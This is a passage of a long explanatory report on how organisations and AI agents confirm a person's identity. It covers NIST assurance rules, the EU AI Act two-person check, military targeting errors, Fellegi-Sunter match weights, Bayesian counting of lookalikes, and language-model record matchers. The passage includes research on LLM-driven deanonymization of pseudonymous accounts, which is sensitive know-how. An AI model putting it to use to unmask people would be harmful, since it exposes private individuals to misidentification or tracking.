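At every level, the organisation must also establish that the details match only one person in the population it serves. A name and birth date that identify one person among 500 employees might match several among 50 million benefit claimants. The organisation must then confirm that the details are accurate and that the evidence belongs to the applicant. Knowing a Social Security number doesn't count as evidence, presumably because many other people and companies may know it too.

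NIST sets numerical limits for components it can test. Software that compares an applicant's face with one claimed identity must falsely match no more than 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, and reject no more than 1 in 100 genuine applicants. At that false-match limit, if 10,000 impostors each presented a random person's passport, about one would pass the face comparison. Real impostors may succeed more often, because they can choose someone who looks like them or use a relative's passport.

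For searches against many faces, NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 searches. The test must use a gallery at least 90 percent as large as the one planned for real use, so that a supplier can't get a good result by testing on a small gallery. The British police software described earlier would have exceeded this limit at a threshold of 0.8. NIST also requires a person to review a match from such a search before the organisation refuses to enrol an applicant because of it.

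NIST requires that in one-to-one checks, no demographic group have an error rate more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate. This limit would not have applied to the British software, which performed searches, but at a threshold of 0.8 its false-match rates for Asian and Black volunteers were more than 25 percent above its average. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everyone, which rules out adjusting it by race.

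There is no required match probability for the process as a whole. That probability would depend on how many applicants are impostors and how skilled they are, and both can change within weeks. NIST recommends that organisations track confirmed and suspected fraud, and how many people fail or abandon the process. The service must notify each successful applicant at a validated address and explain how to dispute the check, so that anyone who has been impersonated has a chance to find out.

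### Two people to confirm a face match

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification systems, which include cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone checks its owner's face.

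According to the explanatory text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, one of the two people who must confirm a match can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate confirmations may be sufficient. Suppose that each reviewer would wrongly accept one false match in five. If their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 25. But both see the same lookalike, so the real improvement will probably be smaller, and smaller still if the second reviewer knows what the first decided.

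The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. The exception applies only if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. The strongest argument for it is that waiting for a second reviewer could cause a dangerous delay in an emergency, but that would justify exempting urgent cases more readily than a whole field of work.

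No error rate is available because the AI Act rule does not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the rule won't cover an agent that identifies people by name, email address or writing style, though such an agent can also report the wrong person to an employer or the police.

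### Positive identification in war

Soldiers use the term "positive identification" to mean establishing that someone is a legitimate target, not who he is. The instruction card that US forces carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier can lawfully fire at an enemy fighter without knowing his name, but would be wrong to attack a civilian who takes no part in the fighting, even if he knew the civilian's name, address and family.

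US military targeting rules generally depend on a person's status or conduct. US forces have not defined the "reasonable certainty" standard as a percentage. Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. Some policies have been stricter. The Obama administration's 2013 policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Personal identity mattered more under that policy because many of the targets were particular individuals.

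On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They saw one at a suspected Islamic State location and followed it for about eight hours before the strike. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, later called the strike a tragic mistake and said his forces had acted on a standard of reasonable certainty.

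The drone hit the car that its operators meant to hit, but they wrongly believed that the driver was a bomber. They interpreted his ordinary errands in the light of that belief, so each hour of surveillance seemed to add evidence. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike for the Air Force, found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and failures of communication. The rule did not require the operators to learn the driver's name or employer, but doing so might have given them a reason to doubt that he was a bomber.

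There is no reliable rate of misidentification per strike. Azmat Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) examined the US military's records of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military attributed only 4 percent of its confirmed cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. An organisation that investigates its own mistakes from a distance may not discover that it attacked the wrong people.

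### Counting evidence without stating a probability

| Rule | Action it guards | Evidence required | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital accreditation | Care, treatment and services | At least two patient identifiers, never a room number | Under 1 in 1,000 orders overall; up to 2 in 1,000 in emergency departments |
| California privacy requests | Disclosing, deleting or correcting personal information | "Reasonable" or "reasonably high" certainty, for example two or three matching details | None published |
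| California data-broker deletion | Deleting a person's records | Exact match on a listed identifier or on every part of a combination | None published |
| NIST assurance levels | Opening an account with an online service | One or two pieces of graded evidence, with supervision and biometrics at level 3 | None for the whole process; one-to-one face checks may falsely match at most 1 in 10,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by two trained people, with exceptions | None; applies from 2 December 2027 |
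| US military positive identification | Attacking a person or object | Reasonable certainty of a legitimate military target | No reliable rate per strike |

Most of these rules require several identifiers or corroboration, and the accuracy duty in US credit reporting is similar in that it requires reasonable procedures. The main advantage of such requirements is that someone else can audit compliance. An inspector can watch a nurse ask for two identifiers, and a regulator can check whether two names appear in a log. To audit a claim of 99 percent confidence, an inspector would need to find out which of hundreds of decisions were wrong. A written requirement is also harder to relax unnoticed than a software threshold. British police chiefs lowered one such threshold without telling the public.

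A rule that requires two identifiers can be satisfied by weak evidence. The public hospital system in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, once had 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia in its records, and 231 of them had the same birth date as another Maria Garcia. For about one in eleven, an agent could match both name and birth date and still have at least two candidates. If there were exactly two and nothing else to separate them, the probability of a correct match would be 50 percent, even though the agent had complied with the rule. A medical record number and a photograph would also satisfy the rule, and they would almost always identify the right patient.

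Matching identifiers may not be independent evidence. An agent might find the same phone number and address in three databases and treat this as corroboration, even though two of the entries were copied from the third. If the original entry is wrong, all three will match the wrong person. Similarly, a second reviewer's signature adds almost no evidence if that reviewer simply trusted the first.

The right check also depends on the kind of mistake it must prevent. A name and birth date work fairly well against accidental mix-ups, the main concern in a hospital, but are nearly useless against an abusive former husband who knows both. NIST's rules are designed to stop impostors, so they require the applicant to prove control of a document, account or address. That works when the person is present and wants to be identified. An agent searching for someone who doesn't know about the search can't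 ask for a passport, so it may accept whatever details it finds online as proof.

An organisation can keep the advantages of a simple rule if it first measures how often each combination of identifiers leads to the wrong person in its own records. It could then permit only the combinations that meet the confidence required for a given action. In Harris County, a name and birth date might be enough to send a neutral appointment reminder but not to release a test result. The agent would follow a checklist that an inspector could audit, and the organisation would have evidence of how reliably each item on it identifies a person.

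## Scoring how well the identifying details fit

An agent can score each matching identifier by how well it separates one person from another, so that a medical record number counts for more than a very common name. A rule that just asks for two matching identifiers gives both the same credit. *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) describes using such scores to match 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages by computer. Two records that both showed one parent born in Switzerland and the other in New Zealand got much more credit for the match than two that both showed parents born in British Columbia. In checks on part of the files, the computer found about 98.3 percent of the possible links, and 0.7 percent of its links were wrong.

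Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter generalized the idea in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. Software that matches hospital records and voter files still uses their theory.

### Match weights

The Fellegi-Sunter model uses two probabilities for each identifier. The first, m, is the chance that the identifier agrees when two records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because people move and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when the records belong to different people. Agreement adds log2(m/u) bits to the match weight, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)) bits, which is normally negative. A one-bit finding is twice as likely if the records belong to the same person as if they belong to different people, and a ten-bit finding is about 1,000 times as likely.

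Suppose a hospital's agent has a referral letter with a full name, a birth date and a town, and finds a patient record that might belong to the same person.

| Identifier | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 13.2 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/20,000 | 14.2 | −5.1 |
| Town | 0.8 | 0.01 | 6.3 | −2.3 |

For the birth date, u is roughly one divided by the number of days in 55 years. For the town, m is low because people move house, so a different town lowers the score by only 2.3 bits.

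If all three identifiers agree, the match weight is about 34 bits. If only the town differs, it is about 25 bits. A weight of 34 bits means that this much agreement is about 15 billion times as likely when the records belong to the same person as when they belong to two different people. The probability of a match depends on both this weight and how many other people the search could have returned.

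### Two cut-offs and a region for clerical review

Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two cut-off scores. Software links two records if their score is above the upper cut-off, treats them as different people if it is below the lower one, and sends them to a clerk if it is in between. The table shows how often each pattern of agreement would occur, based on the hospital's figures.

| What agrees | Match weight | Share of same-person pairs | Frequency among different people |
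|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | 73.7% | 1 in 20 billion |
| Name and birth date | 25 | 18.4% | 1 in 200 million |
| Birth date and town | 16 | 3.9% | 1 in 2 million |
| Name and town | 14 | 2.3% | 1 in 1 million |
| Birth date only | 8 | 1.0% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Name only | 6 | 0.6% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Town only | −3 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| Nothing | −12 | 0.03% | 99 in 100 |

With cut-offs at 30 and 10 bits, the software automatically links 73.7 percent of the same-person pairs, sends 24.6 percent to a clerk and misses 1.7 percent. Lowering the upper cut-off to 20 bits raises the share linked automatically to 92.2 percent, but it also makes false matches 100 times as common, at one in 200 million pairs of different people.

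Fellegi and Sunter proved that this rule sends the fewest pairs to clerks of any rule that uses the same comparisons and keeps the rates of false and missed matches within the same limits. The organisation sets those limits beforehand. The proof does not weigh the harm of a false match against that of a missed one, so whoever deploys an agent still has to base the limits on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

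The proof also assumes that the probabilities of each pattern are correct. With ten identifiers that can each agree or disagree, there are 1,024 patterns, usually too many to estimate one by one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assumed that identifiers agree or disagree independently of one another, both among records of the same person and among records of different people. For example, an error in a person's name must not make an error in their address more likely, and two people who happen to share a name must not be more likely to share an address. The theorem holds without this assumption, but adding up separate weights for each identifier depends on it.

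Often there are no pairs with known answers from which to measure m and u, so the usual solution is to estimate them with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts from guesses, works out how likely each pair is to be a match, re-estimates m and u from those likelihoods, and repeats until the values settle. The US Census Bureau ran it separately for 457 regions in 1990, because the best values differed even between neighbouring ones. Winkler, in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage*, reports a false-match rate of 0.2 percent, which the bureau checked through extensive fieldwork. He also warns that the groups the algorithm finds in the data may not correspond to matches and non-matches.

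### Common and rare names

A single value of u for names is an average, so it is wrong for almost everyone. Newcombe and colleagues noted that agreement on a particular value is worth about −log2 of its frequency, and Fellegi and Sunter built the same adjustment into their model. Agreement on the name in the hospital's letter is worth 9.9 bits instead of 13.2 if one person in 1,000 has that name, and 23.2 bits if one in 10 million does. Without the adjustment, the agent would be overconfident about every Maria Garcia in Harris County and would send people with unusual names to review unnecessarily.

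An agent should measure a name's frequency among the people its search could return, because a surname that is rare in a country may be common in one district. Even accurate frequencies for single names can mislead, because some names tend to occur together. Nearly 80 percent of the surname pairs in the British Columbia marriages occurred only once, which made the pair an excellent identifier for a couple. But two Indian names, one passed from mother to daughter and the other from father to son, appeared together in about 100 marriages.

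### Identifiers that agree together

Winkler, in *Matching and Record Linkage*, gives the example of "John K Smith, Jr" and "John Smith" at the same rural address, who could be one man or a father and son. Spouses often share a surname, address and telephone number. Twins also share a birth date, and usually a town.

Suppose an agent scores surname and street address separately. A match on a surname held by one person in 1,000 adds 9.9 bits of evidence. A match on an address, with m at 0.8 and u at one in 100,000, adds 16.3 bits, which brings the total to about 26. But the other people at that address are mostly relatives, and perhaps half share the surname. Once the address matches, a matching surname adds only log2(0.95/0.5), or 0.9 bits. The true total is about 17 bits, so the agent has overstated the evidence by a factor of 500.

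This kind of error shows up in real data. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports on a study that linked English hospital records of babies to those of their mothers, in which multiple births made up 2.7 percent of the true matches but 19.7 percent of the false ones. In the 1990 census, most pairs that needed clerical review were people in the same household whose first name and age were both missing.

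Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would tolerate some dependence between identifiers if the files held enough identifying information. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021) point out in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that match weights can be wrong and still put the candidates in roughly the right order, whereas turning them into match probabilities requires stronger assumptions. An agent deciding whether to act needs the probability, so dependence is a bigger problem for it than for a researcher who only wants the best available link. The agent can score surname and address as one combined identifier, or look for a detail that separates members of a household, such as a first name.

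### Typing errors, changed names and missing details

Strict comparison counts "Jonh" and "John" as different names. Newcombe and colleagues reduced this problem with a phonetic code, which keeps a surname's first letter and turns the rest into three digits, so that many misspellings produce the same code. Spelling differences affected 4.4 percent of their linked couples, but only 1.6 percent had different codes.

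Modern software often gives partial credit based on how similar two strings are. This can score different names too high and variants of the same name too low. Dasanaike (2026) points out in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* that, on a common similarity scale from 0 to 1, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50.

Transliteration causes larger losses. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created synthetic bank customers from people on the British and EU sanctions lists and searched the lists for them with string-matching software. The search found every customer whose name was copied exactly, but only 69 percent of those given the Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a language model that compares names by their numerical representations raised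 this to 74 percent.

Some disagreements between records reflect real changes in a person's details rather than errors. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* found that software matched men correctly more often than women, and attributes this mainly to women changing their surname at marriage. Among the people the software failed to link correctly, 64.7 percent had completely different surnames on the two records. A single value of m for surnames, applied to both sexes, is therefore too high for women in places where they commonly change their names.

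A missing identifier leaves the match weight unchanged. This is fair if the identifier's absence is unrelated to whether the records match, but the evidence is still lost. If the hospital's letter omits the birth date, the weight cannot exceed 20 bits, so even a perfect fit on name and town goes to a clerk when the upper cut-off is 30. During the 1990 census, clerical review grew dramatically in three regions within a week because two keypunch operators had bypassed the checks on year of birth, which left all their records without a usable age.

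Simple rules can handle missing details worse than weights do. The rule that linked English hospital admissions until at least 2015 treated two records with the same sex, birth date and postcode as one person's unless they had different National Health Service numbers. It would therefore match same-sex twins at one address if either twin's number was missing. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested the rule on 166,406 intensive-care admissions of children and young people. It made only 176 false matches, but 131 involved a missing number.

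### Candidates that nobody compares

Two lists of 300,000 businesses contain 90 billion possible pairs. In Winkler's example, comparing only pairs with the same postal code reduces this to 30 million. Linkage specialists call this step blocking. It lowers the number of false matches, but software that blocks on postal code can't link the records of someone who has moved, however well the other details fit. Fellegi and Sunter showed how to add these losses to the missed-match rate, which is too low without them.

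An agent's search query can also exclude the right person before any match is judged. In Huyut's test, the string search failed to find 31 percent of listed people under the Turkish spelling of their names. Those people never reached the language models that were supposed to judge the matches, so improving the models would not have helped.

A second search that leaves out the doubtful identifier can recover many of the missed matches. Newcombe and colleagues calculated that two more passes through their files, each ignoring one of the surname codes, would cut the links they lost to misspelling from 1.6 percent to about 0.16 percent. In 1959, they did not think this was worth the computer time. Agents can repeat a search with little computing time, but each extra search also returns more records of other people.

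### Which groups suffer more errors

The English hospital rule falsely matched 0.2 percent of the record pairs it should have kept apart and missed 4.1 percent of those it should have linked. Compared with White patients, Asian patients had 3.2 times the odds of at least one false match and 1.35 times the odds of a missed match. Black patients had 4.1 times the odds of at least one false match and 3.6 times the odds of a missed match. The false-match figures are based on few cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Black patients runs from 1.8 to 9.4. Male patients had 1.8 times the odds of a false match, and younger children had more errors of both kinds.

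Other studies have also tended to find more missed matches among ethnic minorities. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage*, a study of mental health patients in South London, found that patients in every other recorded ethnic group were less likely to be matched than White patients. *Data Linkage*, a review of earlier research, found 14 studies that compared ethnic groups, of which seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, native-born mothers had the lower linkage rate because more of them used private hospitals that did not record their full names.

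The Australian result suggests that record quality may matter more than ethnicity itself. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with 62,000 manually reviewed record pairs from Indiana. The paper's version of the Fellegi-Sunter model found 70 to 97 percent of the true matches, depending on age group and database, and did worst where details were missing or contradictory. For Asian, Black and White people alike, it was less accurate on newborn-screening records than on a statewide network of patient records. But the comparison by race left out pairs in which either record gave no race, so it may have missed some of the people with the poorest records.

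An organisation can correct part of the imbalance by estimating m and u from records like those of the people it serves. Better values of m will recover some missed matches, but they will not separate two people who share a common name and have no other details on file. The organisation has to collect another identifier for those people.

### Scoring evidence from web pages

Suppose an agent finds three web pages that give the same town for a candidate. If it adds the town's weight three times, it gets 19 bits instead of 6.3, which multiplies the apparent odds by 6,400. Pages copied from one source, like copied database entries, should count only once, so the agent has to trace each detail to its origin. Identical wording or a shared mistake suggests copying.

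Even three independent pages should add much less than three times what one page adds to the score. They make it more certain that the candidate lives in the town, but one in 100 other people lives there too, and independent pages could confirm the same about any of them. Agreement on the town can never add more than log2(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, however many pages report it. To raise the score further, the agent needs a different kind of detail.

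If the agent put the town in the search query, a matching town adds nothing to the weight, because every result has that town. Searching by town has already made the candidate pool smaller, so the agent must not count the town again in the weight.

A contradiction has to lower the score. If the name and town agree but a page gives a different birth date, the match weight is about 14 bits, compared with 34 if the date had agreed. An agent that collects only supporting details would ignore the date and report about 20. An agent may also dismiss a mismatch in the town by supposing that the candidate has moved. But m for the town is 0.8 because people move, so the 2.3-bit penalty for a mismatch already allows for that explanation.

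The penalty should depend on how often the source is wrong. If a register gives the right birth date 999 times in 1,000, a conflict with it should subtract about 10 bits, twice the penalty in the hospital's example. If a page doesn't mention a birth date, the penalty is zero. The agent should score each new page before merging its details into a profile.

### Language models as record matchers

Language models can recognise Bob as Robert without anyone estimating m or u. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested several models in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, using pairs of entries from sanctions lists and similar sources that professional analysts had already judged. A conventional matcher found 99.4 percent of the true matches, but only 84.5 percent of the matches it reported were right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 99.1 percent of the true matches, and 98.8 percent of the matches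 it reported were right. The conventional matcher gave a score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different national ID numbers and fathers.

The test was in some ways easier than an agent's work. A third of the pairs were matches that followed automatically from other matches, which improved every method's results. About 77 percent of the pairs were matches, and the standard instructions told the models to assume a match unless they found a contradiction. A web page that gives only a common name has almost no details that could contradict a match, so an agent with those instructions would accept most namesakes.

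Dasanaike compared a system built on language models, EnsembleLink, with two Fellegi-Sunter programs, fastLink and Splink. For North Carolina voters who had changed address, all three performed about equally well using only name and birth year. fastLink and Splink failed almost completely at matching names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to English ones. Splink found 2.6 percent of those matches, compared with 69.5 percent for EnsembleLink.

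Dasanaike then removed the right record for one search in five. Among the voters whose records were missing, EnsembleLink linked 6.5 percent to somebody else, Splink 8.8 percent and fastLink 1.8 percent. A system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so for only 1.0 percent. But in the cross-language test, which included organisations and places, EnsembleLink returned a wrong match for 33.6 percent of the absent names, and the GPT-5.2 system for 28.9 percent. Language models have made it much easier to find a plausible match across languages, but they still often return a wrong one when the right record is missing.

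An agent can do better if it can leave cases undecided. Dasanaike gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 of EnsembleLink's cross-language matches to check with web searches. It reached no judgment on about a third, many of them obscure or shared names, and was right on more than 90% of the rest.

Models can also set their cut-off in the wrong place. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked small models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to one person. When the questions were in Marathi, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It rejected nearly all the non-matching pairs in both scripts. Its internal scores usually ranked the matching pairs higher, but its cut-off for answering yes was too high. Adding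 one constant to those scores raised its accuracy on Devanagari names, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5 to 87.9 percent.

In Huyut's bank experiment, models sent fewer innocent customers to investigators than a plain rule did, but they also dismissed alerts about some listed people. The bank's written policy allowed staff to dismiss an alert only if the birth date clearly conflicted or the name was clearly different. A rule that checked dates but could not judge names wrongly passed 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to investigators, while three openly available models passed on between 0.6 and 16.9. After Huyut excluded some faulty test cases, the models had dismissed alerts for 1.6 to 2.2 percent of the listed people whose alerts they saw, and the rule had dismissed none.

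The three models made different errors. One treated small date errors as conflicts despite a policy against doing so, and another often judged names to be different because of typing errors or changes in word order. The third usually assessed the name and date correctly but dismissed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong. Huyut suggests using a rule to compare dates and a model to compare names, but did not test the combination.

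The Fellegi-Sunter model can easily include a language model's judgment of two names as an identifier with its own m and u. Suppose tests show that the language model outputs "same name" for 98 percent of same-person pairs (m) and for one in 1,000 pairs of different people (u). That output then adds log2(0.98/0.001), or 9.9 bits, of evidence for a match. The tests should use names like those the agent will encounter, since the same output is weaker evidence for a common name and may have a different weight in another script. The language model should be given only the names, because if it is also given birth dates, its output will partly reflect them and the agent will count the same evidence twice.

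## Counting the other people who fit

A match weight measures how well one candidate fits, but not how many other people might fit just as well. In the hospital example, two records are about 184 million times as likely to agree on full name and birth date if they belong to the same person as if they belong to different people. Yet if the agent finds a record that matches on both by searching a country of 300 million people, it has probably found the wrong person.

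Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why:

posterior odds = prior odds × combined likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the agent compares any identifiers, that the candidate is the person sought. If all 300 million people are equally likely, these odds are about 1 to 300 million. Each matching identifier multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, m/u, whose logarithm is the match weight. The ratio is 9,500 for the name and 19,400 for the birth date, so together they multiply the odds by 184 million. The posterior odds are therefore 184 million to 300 million, or 0.61 to 1, which is a match probability of 0.61/1.61, or 38 percent. The town can then raise or lower that probability considerably.

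| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and birth date agree, town unknown | 184 million | 0.61 | 38% |
| Name, birth date and town agree | 14.7 billion | 49 | 98% |
| Name and birth date agree, town differs | 37 million | 0.12 | 11% |

Counting people gives the same answers and is easier to picture. One person in 10,000 has the name, so about 30,000 people in the country have it, and about 1.5 of them share the birth date by chance. The right person's own record agrees on both details with a probability of 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.92. The match probability is

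p = a / (a + E)

where a is the probability that the right person's record is in the pool and fits this well, and E is the expected number of other people who fit equally well. Here p is 0.92/(0.92 + 1.5), or 38 percent. If the town agrees, E falls to 0.015, because only one lookalike in 100 lives there. If the town differs, nearly all the lookalikes remain, but a falls to 0.18 because the right person's record would usually show the right town.

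A name with 30,000 holders is unusually common. Among registered US voters, 12,553 are named Maria Rodriguez, and 4,333 combinations of first and last name each have at least 1,000 holders, according to Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations*. For a name with 1,000 holders, the expected number of other people with the same birth date would be only about 0.05, so a match on name and birth date alone would give a 95 percent probability of having the right person.

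### What the agent knows before it searches

An agent that knows nothing else can start by treating everyone in the country as equally likely to be the person sought. Suppose it knows that the person works at a firm of 200 people. The expected number of other employees with the same full name is only 0.02, so a matching name gives a match probability of 98 percent. In the whole country, a match on name alone would give 0.003 percent.

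If the agent thinks there is only an even chance that the person works at the firm, a falls from 0.95 to 0.475, but the match probability is still 96 percent because a group of 200 people is unlikely to include a namesake by chance. A small pool helps much less when the identifier is weak. If a is 0.95 but the agent has only the first name Daniel, which one person in 100 at the firm has, there are about two other Daniels and the match probability is about 32 percent.

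An agent therefore can't use the same cut-off for match weights in every search. The clinic in the earlier example needed 99.8 percent confidence to email a test result without checking. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, a record that agrees on name and birth date but shows a different town reaches 99.9 percent, if the person sought is definitely a patient there. In a national search, a record that agrees on all three details reaches only 98 percent. The second record fits better but fails the clinic's requirement because a national search includes many more people who could match by chance.

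When the pool grows tenfold, so does the expected number of lookalikes, and the agent needs another log2(10), or 3.3, bits of evidence to be as sure as before. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much worse a system built on language models performs as the pool grows. Given a person's LinkedIn profile, the system had to pick out the same person's account on the discussion site Hacker News. The researchers had removed names and other direct identifiers from the accounts, and the right account was always in the pool.

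With its cut-off set so that 90 percent of the matches it returned were right, the system found 68.3 percent of the people it was looking for among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. A simpler method that returned the most similar profile dropped from 47.6 to 26.6 percent. The full system lost about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool, and if that trend continued, it would still find about 45 percent of people among a million candidates. Much larger pools make the task harder, but when people have written a lot about themselves, the text often holds enough evidence to identify them anyway.

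### When the person sought is not in the pool

The hospital calculation assumed that the right person's record was in the pool. If it may not be, the match probability depends on how likely the person sought is to be listed compared with the lookalikes. Suppose half the people in the country have a web page giving their name and birth date. If the person sought is as likely as anyone else to have one, both a and E halve, and the match probability remains 38 percent. But if this person is very private and has only a 10 percent chance of being listed, a falls to 0.09 while E is 0.75, and the match probability is 11 percent. An agent looking for a private person with a well-known namesake will probably find the namesake.

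The same problem affects the accuracy of a whole system, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Precision is the share of returned matches that are right. The other symbols are:

- **π** is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the pool.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate or recall, is the share of searches for people in the pool that return the right person.
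- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of searches for people in the pool that return somebody else. (In face recognition, the term usually means the error rate per pair of images.)
- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for absent people that return anybody at all.

Suppose a system finds half of the people in the pool, returns the wrong person for 2 percent of them, and returns somebody for 2 percent of the people not in the pool. Its precision then depends heavily on π.

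| Share of people sought who are in the pool (π) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If one person in a hundred is findable, 10,000 searches cover 100 people who are in the pool and 9,900 who are absent. The system returns 50 right people and 2 wrong ones for those in the pool, and 198 strangers for those who are absent. Only 50 of its 250 answers are right, a precision of 20 percent, although the same software scored 96 percent before. To raise precision to 90 percent without losing recall, its developer would have to reduce wrong answers about absent people from one in 50 to about one in 2,800.

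A supplier who tests a system only on people known to be in the pool will therefore report a precision that customers may never get. Lermen and colleagues mostly ran tests of this kind, but one of their tests included people who were not in the pool. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile and had the system match the two. For 5,000 of the earlier profiles, the pool of 10,000 later ones contained no match. From the error rates, they calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, a sufficiently cautious version of the system would still find at least 9 percent of the people who were in the pool, at 90 percent precision.

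The test was too small to establish that last figure. With π at one in 10,000 and recall at 9 percent, precision of 90 percent requires fewer than one wrong answer per million absent people. The researchers searched for only 5,000 absent people, so the system must have made no errors on them at that setting. But a system with a true error rate as high as about 0.06 percent could also make no errors in 5,000 searches, and its precision would be about 1.5 percent. The researchers note that their estimates vary a great deal when findable people are very rare.

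### Two voters with one name and birth date

American election officials have had to decide whether matching names and birth dates show that someone voted twice. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) studied a national file of about 126 million vote records from the 2012 presidential election. About three million pairs of records had the same first name, last name and birth date. The researchers estimated that in 97 percent of these pairs, the votes were cast by two different people.

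Many coincidences arise because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A group of 28 people with the same name and birth year contains 378 pairs, about one of which will share a birthday. A group of 280 contains 39,060 pairs, about 107 of which will share one.

Names also go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age. An earlier method that ignored this would have estimated about 200,000 double votes in the part of the file with the most reliable data, roughly ten times the 21,724 that Goel and colleagues estimated. Births are less common at weekends, and some names are more common among people born on certain dates. Women called June were often born in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, the name's feast day. Allowing for such patterns within the year reduced the estimate by about 25 percent.

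Naming fashions also affect the hospital example. If half of the name's 30,000 holders were born in the same decade as the person sought, about four holders, rather than 1.5, would share that person's birth date, and the match probability would fall from 38 to 18 percent.

The estimate for all voters was one double vote for every 4,000 people who voted. The real number was probably lower, because many people remain registered at an old address and a poll worker can mark the wrong line. One North Carolina politician appeared to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. If officials wrongly recorded votes in 1.3 percent of cases, that would account for nearly all the apparent double votes. In Philadelphia, the researchers compared the signed poll books with the electronic file and found votes wrongly recorded for about 1 percent of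 the people who had not voted.

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of states that shared their voter lists, looked for duplicates by matching first name, last name and birth date. In 2012 it compared more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. Goel and colleagues obtained the pairs that involved Iowa and a record of whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Two different people share those digits only once in 10,000 times.

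Of the 34,900 pairs for which both numbers were on file, 74 percent belonged to one person registered in two states. But among the pairs where both registrations had been used to vote, only 7 of 1,483 belonged to one person, or about one in 200. The pairs in both groups matched on the same kinds of details. The rates differ because the prior odds differ, since people often leave an old registration behind when they move but very rarely vote twice.

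Crosscheck recommended cancelling the older registration when the Social Security digits also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana law required officials to cancel an Indiana registration if it was the older of two with the same name and birth date. In the Iowa data, only the older registration was used to vote in 2,542 of the pairs with matching digits. This can happen when someone moves away and later returns. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each of the seven double votes prevented.

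The digits had correctly identified those 2,542 people, so the harm would have come from cancelling the wrong one of each person's two registrations. Officials who matched only on name and birth date would also have cancelled the registrations of namesakes. Counting the pairs with different digits as well brings the figure to roughly 800 votes at risk for each double vote prevented. Such a policy makes sense only to someone who thinks one double vote does as much harm as blocking hundreds of legitimate voters.

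### The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error

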